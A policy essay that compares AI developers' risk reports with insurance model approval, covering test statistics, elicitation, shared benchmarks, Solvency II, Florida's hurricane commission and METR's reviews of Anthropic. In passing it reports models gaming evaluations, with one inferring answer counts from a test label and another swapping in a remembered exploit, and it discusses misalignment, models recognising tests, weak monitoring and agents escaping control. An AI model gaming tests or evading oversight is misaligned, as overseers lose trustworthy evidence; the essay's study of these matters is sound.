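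With very capable models, testers can run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. To judge whether the model could automate research, METR also used its knowledge of earlier models and some information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, it relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Using such evidence is sensible when the tests are inadequate, but an official cannot put an interview at one company on the same scale as a test score from another.

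#### Why five clean results may be no better than one

It is tempting to think that many failures must add up to strong evidence. Suppose a developer gives its model 60 attempts at a dangerous task and it never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, a statistician looks for the rate *p* at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

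*(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%*

This is the upper 95% limit. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 5%.

Suppose five developers each report zero successes in 60 attempts. Together they have 300 failed attempts, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1%, so the combined evidence seems five times as strong as any one developer's.

But that calculation assumes that all five models have the same success rate. Suppose four of them can never do the task and the fifth succeeds 3% of the time. The fifth would have a 16% chance of failing all 60 of its attempts. The official would then announce a limit of 1%, even though a criminal could choose the model that succeeds 3% of the time.

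Attackers can pick the best model available to them, so the official needs a limit that holds for all five models at once. That limit is higher than the limit for one model because any of the five limits could be wrong. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the official needs to be about 99% confident about each, which raises the limit from 5% to about 7%.

The tests must be interchangeable as well. If one developer's 60 attempts were at a harder task, the model's failures are weak evidence about the easier task that another developer used. Even 60 attempts within one company may be weaker evidence than they seem. If they consisted of ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, there are only six independent results and the upper limit is 39%.

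Repeating a test does not correct for weak elicitation. If all five developers used a poor prompt, 300 failures are good evidence only that the prompt does not work.

### How insurers handle incomplete data

Insurers have long had to combine records of uneven quality. A broker may ask an insurer to cover 5,000 buildings and know the address and value of each, but not the construction of the walls or the age of the roof. Insurers have several remedies:

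- Standard formats give every building a row with the same coded entries for its location, value, use, construction and age. Oasis LMF maintains one such format, Open Exposure Data, which anyone can use.
- Default values fill the gaps. If the insurer does not know what a house is made of, the catastrophe model uses an average for houses in that area.
- Quality scores show how much the insurer knows. A building with a street address and a known construction scores higher than one with only a postcode.
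- Loadings are extra amounts that the insurer adds to the estimated loss or the price, to allow for data that are missing or doubtful.

The earlier example of a timber house in Florida shows how much one missing entry can matter. The house is worth $400,000 and would lose 10% of its value, or $40,000, in the simulated storm. Suppose the insurer does not know the house is timber. In this invented area, 70% of houses are brick and would lose 5%, while 30% are timber and would lose 10%. The model applies the average of 6.5% and estimates a loss of $26,000. Filling in the missing entry raises the estimate by more than half, to $40,000.

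If the insurer's houses are a fair sample of the area, the model's overestimates for brick houses mostly cancel out its underestimates for timber houses. But if the insurer specialises in timber houses, the model underestimates every loss and the total is 35% too low. Default values are therefore safe only when the missing information is unrelated to the risk.

#### Trying the same remedies on AI reports

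A standard format would be the easiest to adopt. STREAM already lists most of the necessary entries, and Illinois will require machine-readable risk summaries. Reuel and colleagues go further by labelling each score with the group of tests, the particular test, the part of that test and the scoring method. An official could then see at once that OpenAI and Anthropic had used different versions of the virology test, but still couldn't convert OpenAI's 59% into a score on the harder version.

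Default values would work badly because there are few frontier models and they change every few months, whereas an insurer can calculate an average from thousands of similar houses. The size of the correction also varies from test to test. Testers often use a version of the model that seldom refuses, assuming it will score higher. For GPT-6 Astra, that version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) but lower on a test about mutations in a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Adding a fixed number of points for a missing setting would therefore sometimes make an official's estimate worse.

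The gaps in AI reports are probably not random either. A company that put little effort into elicitation has a reason not to describe it. If officials filled the gaps with the average effort of companies that did describe theirs, they would repeat the timber insurer's mistake.

Quality scores could help an official decide how much weight to give a result, or whether to use it at all. Using STREAM, an official might ignore any biology result reported without the model version and the elicitation method. However, a low score does not show whether the result is too high or too low, and a useless test may still score well if it is described thoroughly.

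Adding a margin to scores, as insurers add a loading to premiums, is more promising. An official who does not know how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities could assume that the model is more capable than its score suggests. Insurers can judge the size of a loading from past claims. There is no such record for AI, but a government institute could create one by retesting a sample of models with strong elicitation. If the scores rose by 5 to 20 points, the official could add 20 points to any score reported without elicitation details. The institute would have to repeat the retests often, since users keep finding better techniques after a model's release.

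### Linking tests through shared questions

Exam boards compare pupils who sit different papers by putting some of the same questions in both. They use the answers to those questions to work out which paper was harder. AI developers could likewise keep their own tests and add a shared set of questions.

The mathematics comes from item response theory, which Jin and colleagues use to measure how much a model knows about dangerous subjects. In its simplest form, every model has an ability and every question has a difficulty, both on the same scale:

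*Chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

Suppose developer A's model scores 50% on A's own questions, and developer B's model scores 70% on B's. Both models also answer the shared questions, where A's model scores 60% and B's scores 50%. If the shared questions have a difficulty of 0, the formula gives A's model an ability of 0.41 and B's an ability of 0. It also gives A's own questions a difficulty of 0.41 and B's a difficulty of −0.85. B's model got the higher score on its own developer's test because that test was much easier, and A's model would probably have scored 78% on it.

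The precision of the link depends on the number of shared questions. With 20 shared questions, A's model would have answered 12 correctly and B's 10, and chance could easily explain that difference. The gap would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 31 points either way. The developers would need about 190 shared questions to reduce that margin to 10 points.

Linking also assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for the others. This assumption fails if one developer has trained its model on the shared questions, or if one model refuses every question about viruses. Without shared questions, the results cannot be linked at all. Jin and colleagues argue that no later adjustment can make benchmarks comparable unless they were designed to share a scale.

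They therefore tested 12 commercial models from four families using the same procedure. They measured how much dangerous chemistry and biology each model disclosed when asked directly, how well its safeguards withstood repeated attempts to bypass them, and how useful its answers were to an attacker once the safeguards failed. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well their safeguards held, and the models with the strongest safeguards gave answers that were no less useful once those safeguards failed. The researchers chose not to add up the three results, partly because they are in different units. An official would probably need several scales for each danger.

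#### What a minimum common set would need

A common set for one danger would not have to replace the developers' own tests, but it would need to meet some demanding conditions.

- An outside body should write the questions and keep them secret. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some unfinished versions of its models worked out how many answers were correct from a label in the test software.
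- Every developer should use the same kind of model version, the same tools, and the same time and number of attempts. Fixed conditions may suit one model better than another, so each developer should also report the best result it can get by any method. The first result allows comparison, and the second gives a better lower bound.
- One marker should mark all the answers, after a check against human experts.
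- Some questions must be too hard for the best current model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test cannot show whether a later model is better. New questions have to replace old ones regularly, with enough overlap to link each edition to the last.
- The set must be large. Two hundred short questions are affordable, but two hundred hacking tasks that each take a model many hours may not be.

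In biology, the virology test is the closest to a common set. All three developers used some version of it in 2025, and SecureBio itself ran it on GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The model scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen. That score cannot safely be compared with o3's 44%, because it excludes the questions GPT-6 Astra refused, while o3's score may include questions it refused.

Most of these conditions would be easier to meet if one body ran the set on every model, as UK AISI and CAISI do with their own tests. Insurance supervisors get a similar effect by having every firm run its risk model on a common test portfolio. New York's new office might be able to require results on a common set, since it can make rules on what developers report from January 2027.

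## Whether approval and audit can correct for a firm's incentives

An insurer gains from a risk model that shows low losses, because the capital it must hold depends on the risk it reports. Suppose a new model lowers the requirement from €500 million to €400 million. The insurer can use the other €100 million elsewhere, which is worth €8 million a year at an 8% return. An AI developer has a similar interest in tests that show little danger, since it can then release its AI model sooner and with fewer safeguards.

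Insurance supervisors let firms use their own models despite this. They inspect each model before they approve it, compare approved models with one another, and demand more capital where they find a fault. AI developers face nothing this strict, but outside evaluators have begun to review their risk estimates, sometimes with access to a company's internal records.

### Four ways to reach a low estimate

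A developer can lie, for instance by claiming it ran a test it never ran. Laws such as SB 53 are best suited to this problem because they penalise false statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer can also be wrong by accident. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The discovery worsened the company's past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An official who had used the old rating would have relied on an honest mistake.

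Selective testing is harder to punish, because everything the developer reports may be true. If a model scores below a danger threshold in half of all runs, a developer that runs the test four times has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of getting at least one score below it, and can report only that one. A government could prevent this by making developers file their tests, pass marks and number of runs in advance. An auditor would then know which results to ask for.

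Weak elicitation can happen without any intent to mislead. Testers tend to look for a mistake when a score is alarming and to stop when it is reassuring. Each decision may be reasonable, but over many tests, errors that make a model look safe will go uncorrected more often than errors that make it look dangerous. Developers have a reason to elicit some abilities well, since high coding scores attract customers. An auditor should ask for an explanation if a company gave its model many attempts and the best tools on an advertised coding test, but one attempt and no tools on a biology test.

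A developer can also run a test properly, report all of it, and read too much into the result. METR (2026) found an example in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey about staff's use of Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development was very low. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A second reader with the same documents could find this kind of error, which repeating the survey would not have exposed.

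### How European supervisors approve an insurer's model

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its losses in all but the worst 0.5% of years. The insurer in the earlier hurricane example had a 1% chance of losing more than $2 billion in a year and a 0.2% chance of losing more than $6 billion. For hurricanes alone, it would need between $2 billion and $6 billion in capital.

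An insurer can calculate its requirement with a standard formula, which applies the same risk measures to everyone, or with its own internal model. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, considers internal models more accurate because they fit the individual company. The insurer needs its supervisor's approval first, and the Solvency II directive sets six tests:

- Use: the insurer must rely on the model for its own decisions, such as setting prices or buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers). This discourages it from keeping an optimistic model for the supervisor and a realistic one for itself.
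- Statistical quality: the data must be accurate, complete and suitable, and the insurer must justify its assumptions.
- Calibration: the result must protect customers as well as the 99.5% standard does, even if the model measures risk in another way or over another period.
- Profit and loss attribution: at least once a year, the insurer must trace its actual profits and losses to their causes and check them against the model's categories of risk. If a large loss fits none of the categories, the model has missed something.
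- Validation: the insurer must regularly compare the model's results with experience and test how much they change when the assumptions do.
- Documentation: the insurer must write down the model's theory, assumptions and mathematical basis, along with the circumstances in which it does not work well.

The supervisor continues to monitor an approved model, and the insurer needs permission again for every major change. The insurer also cannot go back to the standard formula just because the formula gives a lower figure. If the model stops meeting the tests and the insurer fails to repair it, the supervisor can order a return to the formula. For some defects, the supervisor can instead add a fixed amount of capital to the model's result.

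The standard formula also makes it practical for a supervisor to reject an insurer's own model. The insurer stays in business and calculates its capital by the formula, so the supervisor doesn't have to choose between accepting a doubtful model and closing the company.

The directive's 2025 amendments, which member states must apply from January 2027, make the formula more useful as a benchmark. Insurers with internal models will have to regularly send their supervisors an estimate of the capital the formula would have required. Britain has made approval more flexible after leaving the EU. Since the end of 2024, its Prudential Regulation Authority has been able to approve a model with known limitations and require extra capital to cover them.

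Supervisors cannot check the 99.5% standard directly, because an insurer with a perfect model would have losses above the model's figure only once in 200 years on average. Twenty insurers observed for ten years would have about one such loss in total, and a single financial crisis could hit all twenty at once. Supervisors therefore learn a good deal by comparing the models with each other.

### What supervisors found when they compared approved models

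EIOPA's *Non-Life Underwriting Risk Comparative Study in Internal Models* (2024) covers non-life insurance from 2016 to 2020. National supervisors and EIOPA staff compared each insurer's "capital intensity", which is its required capital divided by its premiums or by the money it has set aside for claims. They found that insurers with similar patterns of profit and loss could hold significantly different amounts of capital. They generally did not find that required capital had fallen gradually over the period, as it might have if insurers had used each model change to lower the figure a little.

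Unusually low figures came mainly from how some insurers treated the profits they expected from future business. Suppose an insurer expects a profit of €20 million next year but would lose €80 million in a 1-in-200 year. The bad year is €100 million worse than expected. The insurer must hold €100 million if it ignores the expected profit, but only €80 million if it counts the profit as a cushion.

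If the expected profit is large enough, this second calculation gives an absurd negative capital requirement, and the supervisors did find negative figures. For example, an insurer that expects to earn €120 million would still earn €20 million in a year that was €100 million worse than expected, so its required capital for this risk would be minus €20 million.

Solvency II leaves insurers some freedom in how they measure risk, and nobody had lied about these models, which supervisors had approved. Within one company, the choice could look like a technical convention, but comparing companies showed how much it mattered. National supervisors followed up with on-site inspections and notified other outliers, and some insurers have already changed their models.

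For most types of policy, the internal models required less capital than the standard formula. The models may understate risk, but insurers with unusually low risks also have the most to gain from applying to use their own models. The figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In past recessions, firms that insure businesses against unpaid bills reduced their cover in time to keep their losses small, so models built on those losses show a low risk. The EIOPA study warns that if these firms could not reduce cover before the next crisis, they might suffer losses they would find hard to absorb. An AI developer's estimate may similarly assume that the company will notice misuse and withdraw the model in time, but the company cannot withdraw a model that the public has downloaded or that thieves have copied.

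#### The same portfolio for every model

The non-life study's designers could reduce one limitation but not remove it. Insurers differ in their customers as well as their models, and an insurer of farmhouses may actually need less capital than an insurer of oil rigs.

A yearly study of market and credit risk avoids this problem because every insurer can run its model on the same imaginary investments. Market risk is the risk that investments lose value, and credit risk is the risk that borrowers fail to pay. An invented example with two insurers, each with €1 billion invested, shows what the study adds.

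| Required capital | Insurer A | Insurer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own investments | €60 million | €90 million | €30 million |
| On the shared test portfolio | €70 million | €80 million | €10 million |

On the shared portfolio, only the models can differ, so they account for €10 million of the gap. The other €20 million comes from differences in what the two insurers own. Without the second row, a supervisor might have attributed all of the gap, or none of it, to insurer A's model.

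The April 2026 edition covered 22 firms in seven countries and found moderate to significant dispersion between their models, so approval had not made the models agree. Neither study includes unapproved models, so the results do not show how much wider the differences would have been without approval. A supervisor also cannot tell from the dispersion which model is right, and anyone who wants one figure still has to choose a model or combine them.

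### Florida's hurricane model commission

Insurers may have the opposite temptation, to overstate hurricane losses. Florida insurers use hurricane models to justify their prices to the state, and a model that predicts heavy losses supports higher prices. The Florida Legislature created a commission in 1995 to judge the models' accuracy and reliability, so that prices would be "neither excessive nor inadequate". When seeking approval for its prices, an insurer must follow the commission's findings and cannot adjust an accepted model to suit itself.

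The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) describes the commission's work in detail. The commission's 38 standards fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing. One standard concerns how well a model reproduces the losses from known hurricanes, and another concerns whether its results make sense, for example whether predicted losses fall as buildings get stronger. The commission revises the standards every odd-numbered year, and the 2025 edition has new sections on companies' use of AI in building the models.

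A company that wants approval submits its documents, and the commission lists any deficiencies. Members of a "professional team" then visit the company to inspect the model. The team's 11 specialists cover meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing. The commission makes the final decision, which the company can appeal, and each acceptance expires after a set time.

Companies need not publish their trade secrets to pass this review. The commission discusses them in closed meetings, which it must record in full, and state law exempts the secrets from public records requests. The Legislature made this exception so that the commission could see every aspect of a model without discouraging companies from submitting one.

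Florida also has the equivalent of a shared test portfolio. The companies run their models on exposure data from the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state body that reimburses insurers after major storms, so the commission can compare their estimates for the same buildings.

The state also has its own model. Florida Statutes' *Public hurricane loss projection model; reporting of data by insurers* requires home insurers to hand over loss and exposure data for this model within 30 days of a request from the insurance regulator or a centre at Florida International University. The regulator can use the model to check an insurer's proposed prices, and insurers can use it for a fee that covers its running costs. The model has to pass the same review as the private models.

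#### The model that Risk Management Solutions withdrew

In 2007 the commission approved one hurricane model each from EQECAT and AIR Worldwide. A third company, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), withdrew its new model after the professional team said the model would not meet the standards, PropertyCasualty360 reported.

The dispute was about how often hurricanes would strike. The standards relied on the long-term historical average. RMS had consulted hurricane researchers and concluded that this average significantly underestimated the danger, because storms would be more frequent for at least the next ten years. Its model offered both estimates, but the team could not verify that the model met all the criteria.

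RMS wanted insurers to manage their risks with the higher, forward-looking estimate and use the historical version, once certified, for dealings with the state. Solvency II's use test exists to prevent this kind of split. But RMS made a serious argument for it, that the standards had fallen behind the science. No hurricane then struck Florida until September 2016. That quiet decade suggests that the commission had reason to be wary of a new method based on expert opinion, though one state's record does not settle how often storms hit the whole coast.

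An official who used only approved models would have seen one side of an ongoing scientific dispute, whoever was right. The problem would be worse for AI, because standards revised every two years would usually be out of date.

Staffing is another difficulty. In November 2025 five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer design. A similar body for AI would have even fewer specialists to choose from.

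### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to a model inspection in AI is a series of reviews by METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined Anthropic's February report. In the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers worked from redacted and unredacted drafts. They had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and their methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

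In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models' risks from February to July. One section concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case for low risk into eight main claims, one of which is that an unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim:

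- experience with the company's earlier models
- experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour
- an examination of how the company trained the current models
- tests of the current models

Each argument alone is meant to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. As a rough illustration, suppose misalignment had a 50% probability before considering the evidence, and each argument triples the odds against it. Four independent arguments would make the odds 81 to 1 against, a probability of about 1%. If one flaw undermined all four, they might be worth no more than a single argument, leaving a probability of 25%. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a shared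 flaw. It would weaken at least the evidence from tests of the current models and from experience with earlier ones.

#### What the October 2026 review found

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

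Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

For a national risk picture, the reasons for a verdict matter as much as the verdict itself. An official who recorded only "low risk, confirmed by METR" would miss that the verdict could become outdated as soon as the company trained a more capable model. A verdict based mainly on strong safeguards might have lasted longer.

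The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who has only the published text therefore cannot assume that the omitted material would not change the risk assessment.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all their conclusions. The veto could still bias the published record as a whole, because readers would have no way of knowing if a company had blocked a critical review.

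#### More access, but less public evidence

Anthropic has since loosened these terms. The Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that in mid-October the company began giving six METR staff office space, company computers and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

On 5 November, METR published two results of its closer access, both about the possibility that AI will speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

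According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report was less reassuring than the public one about how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out most of the uncertainty.

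Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing such information could increase the risk METR was assessing. Florida deals with a similar conflict by letting a public body see everything in a closed meeting. METR's arrangement involves no public body, so readers have to trust the evaluator.

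Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, thinks audits of this kind may be premature. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the danger. Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators.

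The ratings in Anthropic's report support the complaint about vagueness. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, but unless each term is tied to a number, an auditor would struggle to show that either rating is wrong. Cotra's argument is weaker when applied to audits of simpler matters, such as whether a company reported every test it ran or counted its survey answers correctly.

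METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed several companies together, examining the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. Using one evaluator for all four removes some of the differences in interpretation, as EIOPA's studies do for insurers. But the companies took part voluntarily, so the method leaves out any developer that prefers not to be compared.

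### Which insurance tools could work for AI

| Insurance tool | Possible version for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of major model changes | Approval before a developer changes its tests or danger thresholds | A regulator with the power to refuse |
| Use test | Comparison of the filed risk estimate with the one staff rely on | Access to internal records |
| Shared test portfolio | The same case file for every developer to assess | A body to write it and require answers |
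| On-site inspection | Inspectors who can see test logs and unredacted reports | A legal right of entry, and enough experts |
| State-owned model | Government tests and a public risk model | Guaranteed access to AI models and data |
| Standard formula | A presumption of danger unless the developer shows otherwise | An agreed rule with consequences |
| Extra capital | Tighter limits on who may use a model | A common unit for measuring the restriction |
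| Comparison with yearly results | Comparison with incidents and near misses | A record of serious losses |

Approval of changes would be among the easiest tools to adopt, since it needs no data on past disasters. In its August report, Anthropic announced new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, and assessed its models in the same document. The changes may well have been improvements, but when the threshold and the model change together, an outsider cannot easily tell which of them produced the result. A regulator could require one round of results under both the old and new thresholds.

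A use test would also be fairly simple. An inspector could ask for the risk estimate that a company's leaders saw when they decided to release a model and compare it with the version the government received. The company would have to explain any difference in the conclusion or the stated uncertainty. Inspectors could do this without testing the model themselves, though they would need a right to see the internal version.

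Favourable interpretation is hard to measure, but the shared test portfolio could help. A public body could write a case file about an imaginary AI model, with its test scores, safeguards and known weaknesses, and ask every developer to rate the risk. If one developer called it "low" and another "high", the difference would come from their judgement, because the evidence was identical. Developers might answer more cautiously than they do about their own products, just as an insurer could adjust its model to do well on a portfolio it expects. The body could reduce this problem by basing some cases on disguised real reports.

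These tools can reveal a bias, but they do not give the company much reason to correct it. If an insurance supervisor suspects that an insurer's model puts its required capital at €80 million when it should be €100 million, the supervisor can make the insurer hold the extra €20 million while it continues trading. No frontier developer has to hold capital against the harm its AI models might do, so an AI regulator has no capital requirement to adjust.

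Fines at their present level are a poor replacement. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, a new model that adds 10% to sales would bring in about $42 million a month. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company that made a misleading statement to avoid a month's delay could gain far more than it lost, even if the state caught it and imposed the full fine.

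A regulator could instead adjust how many people may use a model. If the risk estimate were doubtful, the regulator might limit the model to vetted organisations until better evidence arrived, much as Anthropic already restricts Mythos. This would give the company a strong reason to produce that evidence. Unlike capital, it would not compensate anyone after a disaster, nor would it reduce the risks of using the model inside the company.

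There is also no standard formula to fall back on, but a government could create a crude one. It might presume that every model above a certain score on a common test can help with biological weapons, and require strong safeguards unless the developer proves otherwise. The rule would have to be strict enough to make an exemption worth applying for. Developers would have good grounds for disputing the cut-off, because it would rest mostly on expert judgement, whereas the formula for insurers draws on decades of claims from many companies.

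The lack of a loss history is the hardest gap to fill. Insurers cannot observe their 1-in-200-year loss either, but they see ordinary losses every year, and a model that gets those wrong is unlikely to be right about the extremes. For AI, retests with strong elicitation could at least measure the bias from weak testing. Shared case files could show which developers are more lenient than the rest, but they would not reveal excessive leniency that all developers shared, because the developers' answers would agree.

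## What to do when risk models disagree

Risk models can give different estimates of the same risk even when a supervisor has approved all of them. Companies have sold hurricane models since the late 1980s and can check them against about a century of storm records, yet the models' estimates still differ widely. AI risk modellers have much less evidence, so their estimates will probably differ more. An official can average several models' estimates to get one figure, but that figure depends on the averaging method and the weight given to each model.

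### How far hurricane models differ

In 2014, estimates of the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane ran from $54 billion to $151 billion. Dietz and Niehörster (2020) cite these figures in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* and add that the three leading modelling companies disagreed about both the average loss and the range around it. Franco (2014) wrote in *Uncertainty in Catastrophe Models* that models often differed "by several factors".

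Each model's estimate is also uncertain. In 2011 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that the true size of a rare hurricane loss lay between 60% and 190% of a model's estimate for the whole United States, and between 25% and 430% for a small area (Canadian Underwriter, *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty*, 2011). Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) explains that a range of this kind has only a 68% chance of containing the true value. If an insurer's model gives a 1-in-100-year loss of $2 billion, the range is $1.2 billion to $3.8 billion if its customers are spread across the country, and $500 million to $8.6 billion if they are concentrated in one small area.

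Much of this uncertainty comes from the shortage of past hurricanes. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Florida has had about 30% of the major hurricanes that struck the United States, so this part of the uncertainty is about 1.8 times as wide for Florida as for the whole country (1 ÷ √0.3). For Texas, with 16%, it is 2.5 times as wide.

The three main modelling companies gave Florida's hurricane commission their own uncertainty ranges, which differed greatly, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter thought all of them were too narrow. A broker has some interest in stressing uncertainty, since it may lead insurers to buy more reinsurance, but the argument from the short storm record does not depend on its motives.

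The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives newer figures for Texas. It compares four models on the same insured buildings, using the storm frequencies that each model's developer expects over the next few years.

| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-250-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | $491 million | $8.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
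| RMS | $413 million | $6.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Impact Forecasting | $345 million | $5.8 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Cotality | $325 million | $5.9 billion | $9.3 billion |

The highest estimate of the 1-in-250-year loss in Texas is 41% above the lowest, compared with 180% in the 2014 range for Florida. The smaller gap doesn't show that the models have converged, because the Texas figures cover a different state and only one insurer's policies, and leave out the uncertainty around each estimate. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the gap between the highest and lowest average annual loss grew from 30% to 51%. The value of the insured property rose by 12% that year. Verisk's estimate rose by 19% with a new version of its model, while Cotality's fell by 1%, also with a new version.

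Flood models can differ much more. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compared seven models. Most gave similar estimates for Florida, but one estimate was about 13 times lower. The paper also cites a study in which two flood models of Los Angeles agreed only about one time in four on which properties were at risk. Two AI risk models could likewise produce similar national totals while disagreeing about which hospitals or power companies are in danger.

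### Two ways to average the same models

Suppose two models estimate a country's yearly losses, in billions of dollars. In each, the chance that losses exceed an amount *L* falls as *L* grows:

*Model A: e^(−L/10)*

*Model B: e^(−L/30)*

The average annual loss is $10 billion in model A and $30 billion in model B. To find the 1-in-100-year loss, an analyst sets each model's formula equal to 0.01 and solves for *L*. Model A gives about $46 billion and model B about $138 billion.

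In severity blending, the analyst averages the models' loss estimates at a given probability. With equal weights, the 1-in-100-year loss is (46 + 138) ÷ 2, or $92 billion.

In frequency blending, the analyst averages the probabilities at one loss, then looks for the loss where that average is 1%:

*½ × e^(−L/10) + ½ × e^(−L/30) = 0.01*

The answer is about $117 billion. At that loss, model A's probability is almost zero and model B's is 2%, so the average is 1%.

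An analyst can also take a geometric average, by multiplying the two figures and taking the square root. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) points out that "a 50–50 blend" can therefore mean four different things.

| Equal-weight blend | 1-in-100-year loss |
|---|---|
| Frequency, geometric | $69 billion |
| Severity, geometric | $80 billion |
| Severity, arithmetic | $92 billion |
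| Frequency, arithmetic | $117 billion |

Both arithmetic blends have an average annual loss of $20 billion, so a government that looked only at averages would not notice the difference between them. Which blend gives the higher loss can also change. For a 1-in-5-year loss, the frequency blend gives $31 billion and the severity blend $32 billion.

If an official thinks each model has a 50% chance of being right, frequency blending is the consistent choice. The chance of a loss above $92 billion is 0.01% under model A and 4.6% under model B, an average of 2.3%. The severity blend's "1-in-100-year loss" of $92 billion is therefore closer to a 1-in-43-year loss. Calder and colleagues defend severity blending on the grounds that a figure midway between two models will not be terribly wrong whichever is right. That may be good enough for a rough guess, but an emergency planner who wanted to limit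 the chance of being overwhelmed to 1% would unknowingly accept more than twice that chance.

Calder and colleagues illustrate the difference with a river crossing. In a version with invented figures, three models each show a channel three metres deep and no water elsewhere, but each puts the channel in a different place. Averaging the depths gives one metre at each of the three places, so the crossing looks safe. Averaging the chance of drowning shows the danger, because a person who cannot swim would drown under every model. Three AI risk models might similarly each predict one disaster but disagree about whether it will involve a pathogen, a power failure or an escaped AI system.

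Frequency blending also keeps the individual simulated events, so an insurer can see which of its losses would come from the same storm, which it can't do after averaging only the totals.

### How insurers choose the weights

The weights given to the models matter as much as the method used to blend them. If the official in the example cuts model B's weight from 50% to 10%, the frequency blend of the 1-in-100-year loss falls from $117 billion to about $71 billion.

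Calder and colleagues want insurers to test each model thoroughly, find independent evidence for the weight each model gets, and have a committee approve the weights. If one model is clearly better than the rest, they would use it alone. However, there is no standard way to turn such evidence into a percentage weight. In 2011 Guy Carpenter called the best method "still unresolved".

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers, combines the results of six approved hurricane models. Its actuaries rank the models by the average annual loss each gives for the fund, then assign weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from lowest loss to highest (*2026 Ratemaking Formula Report*, 2026).

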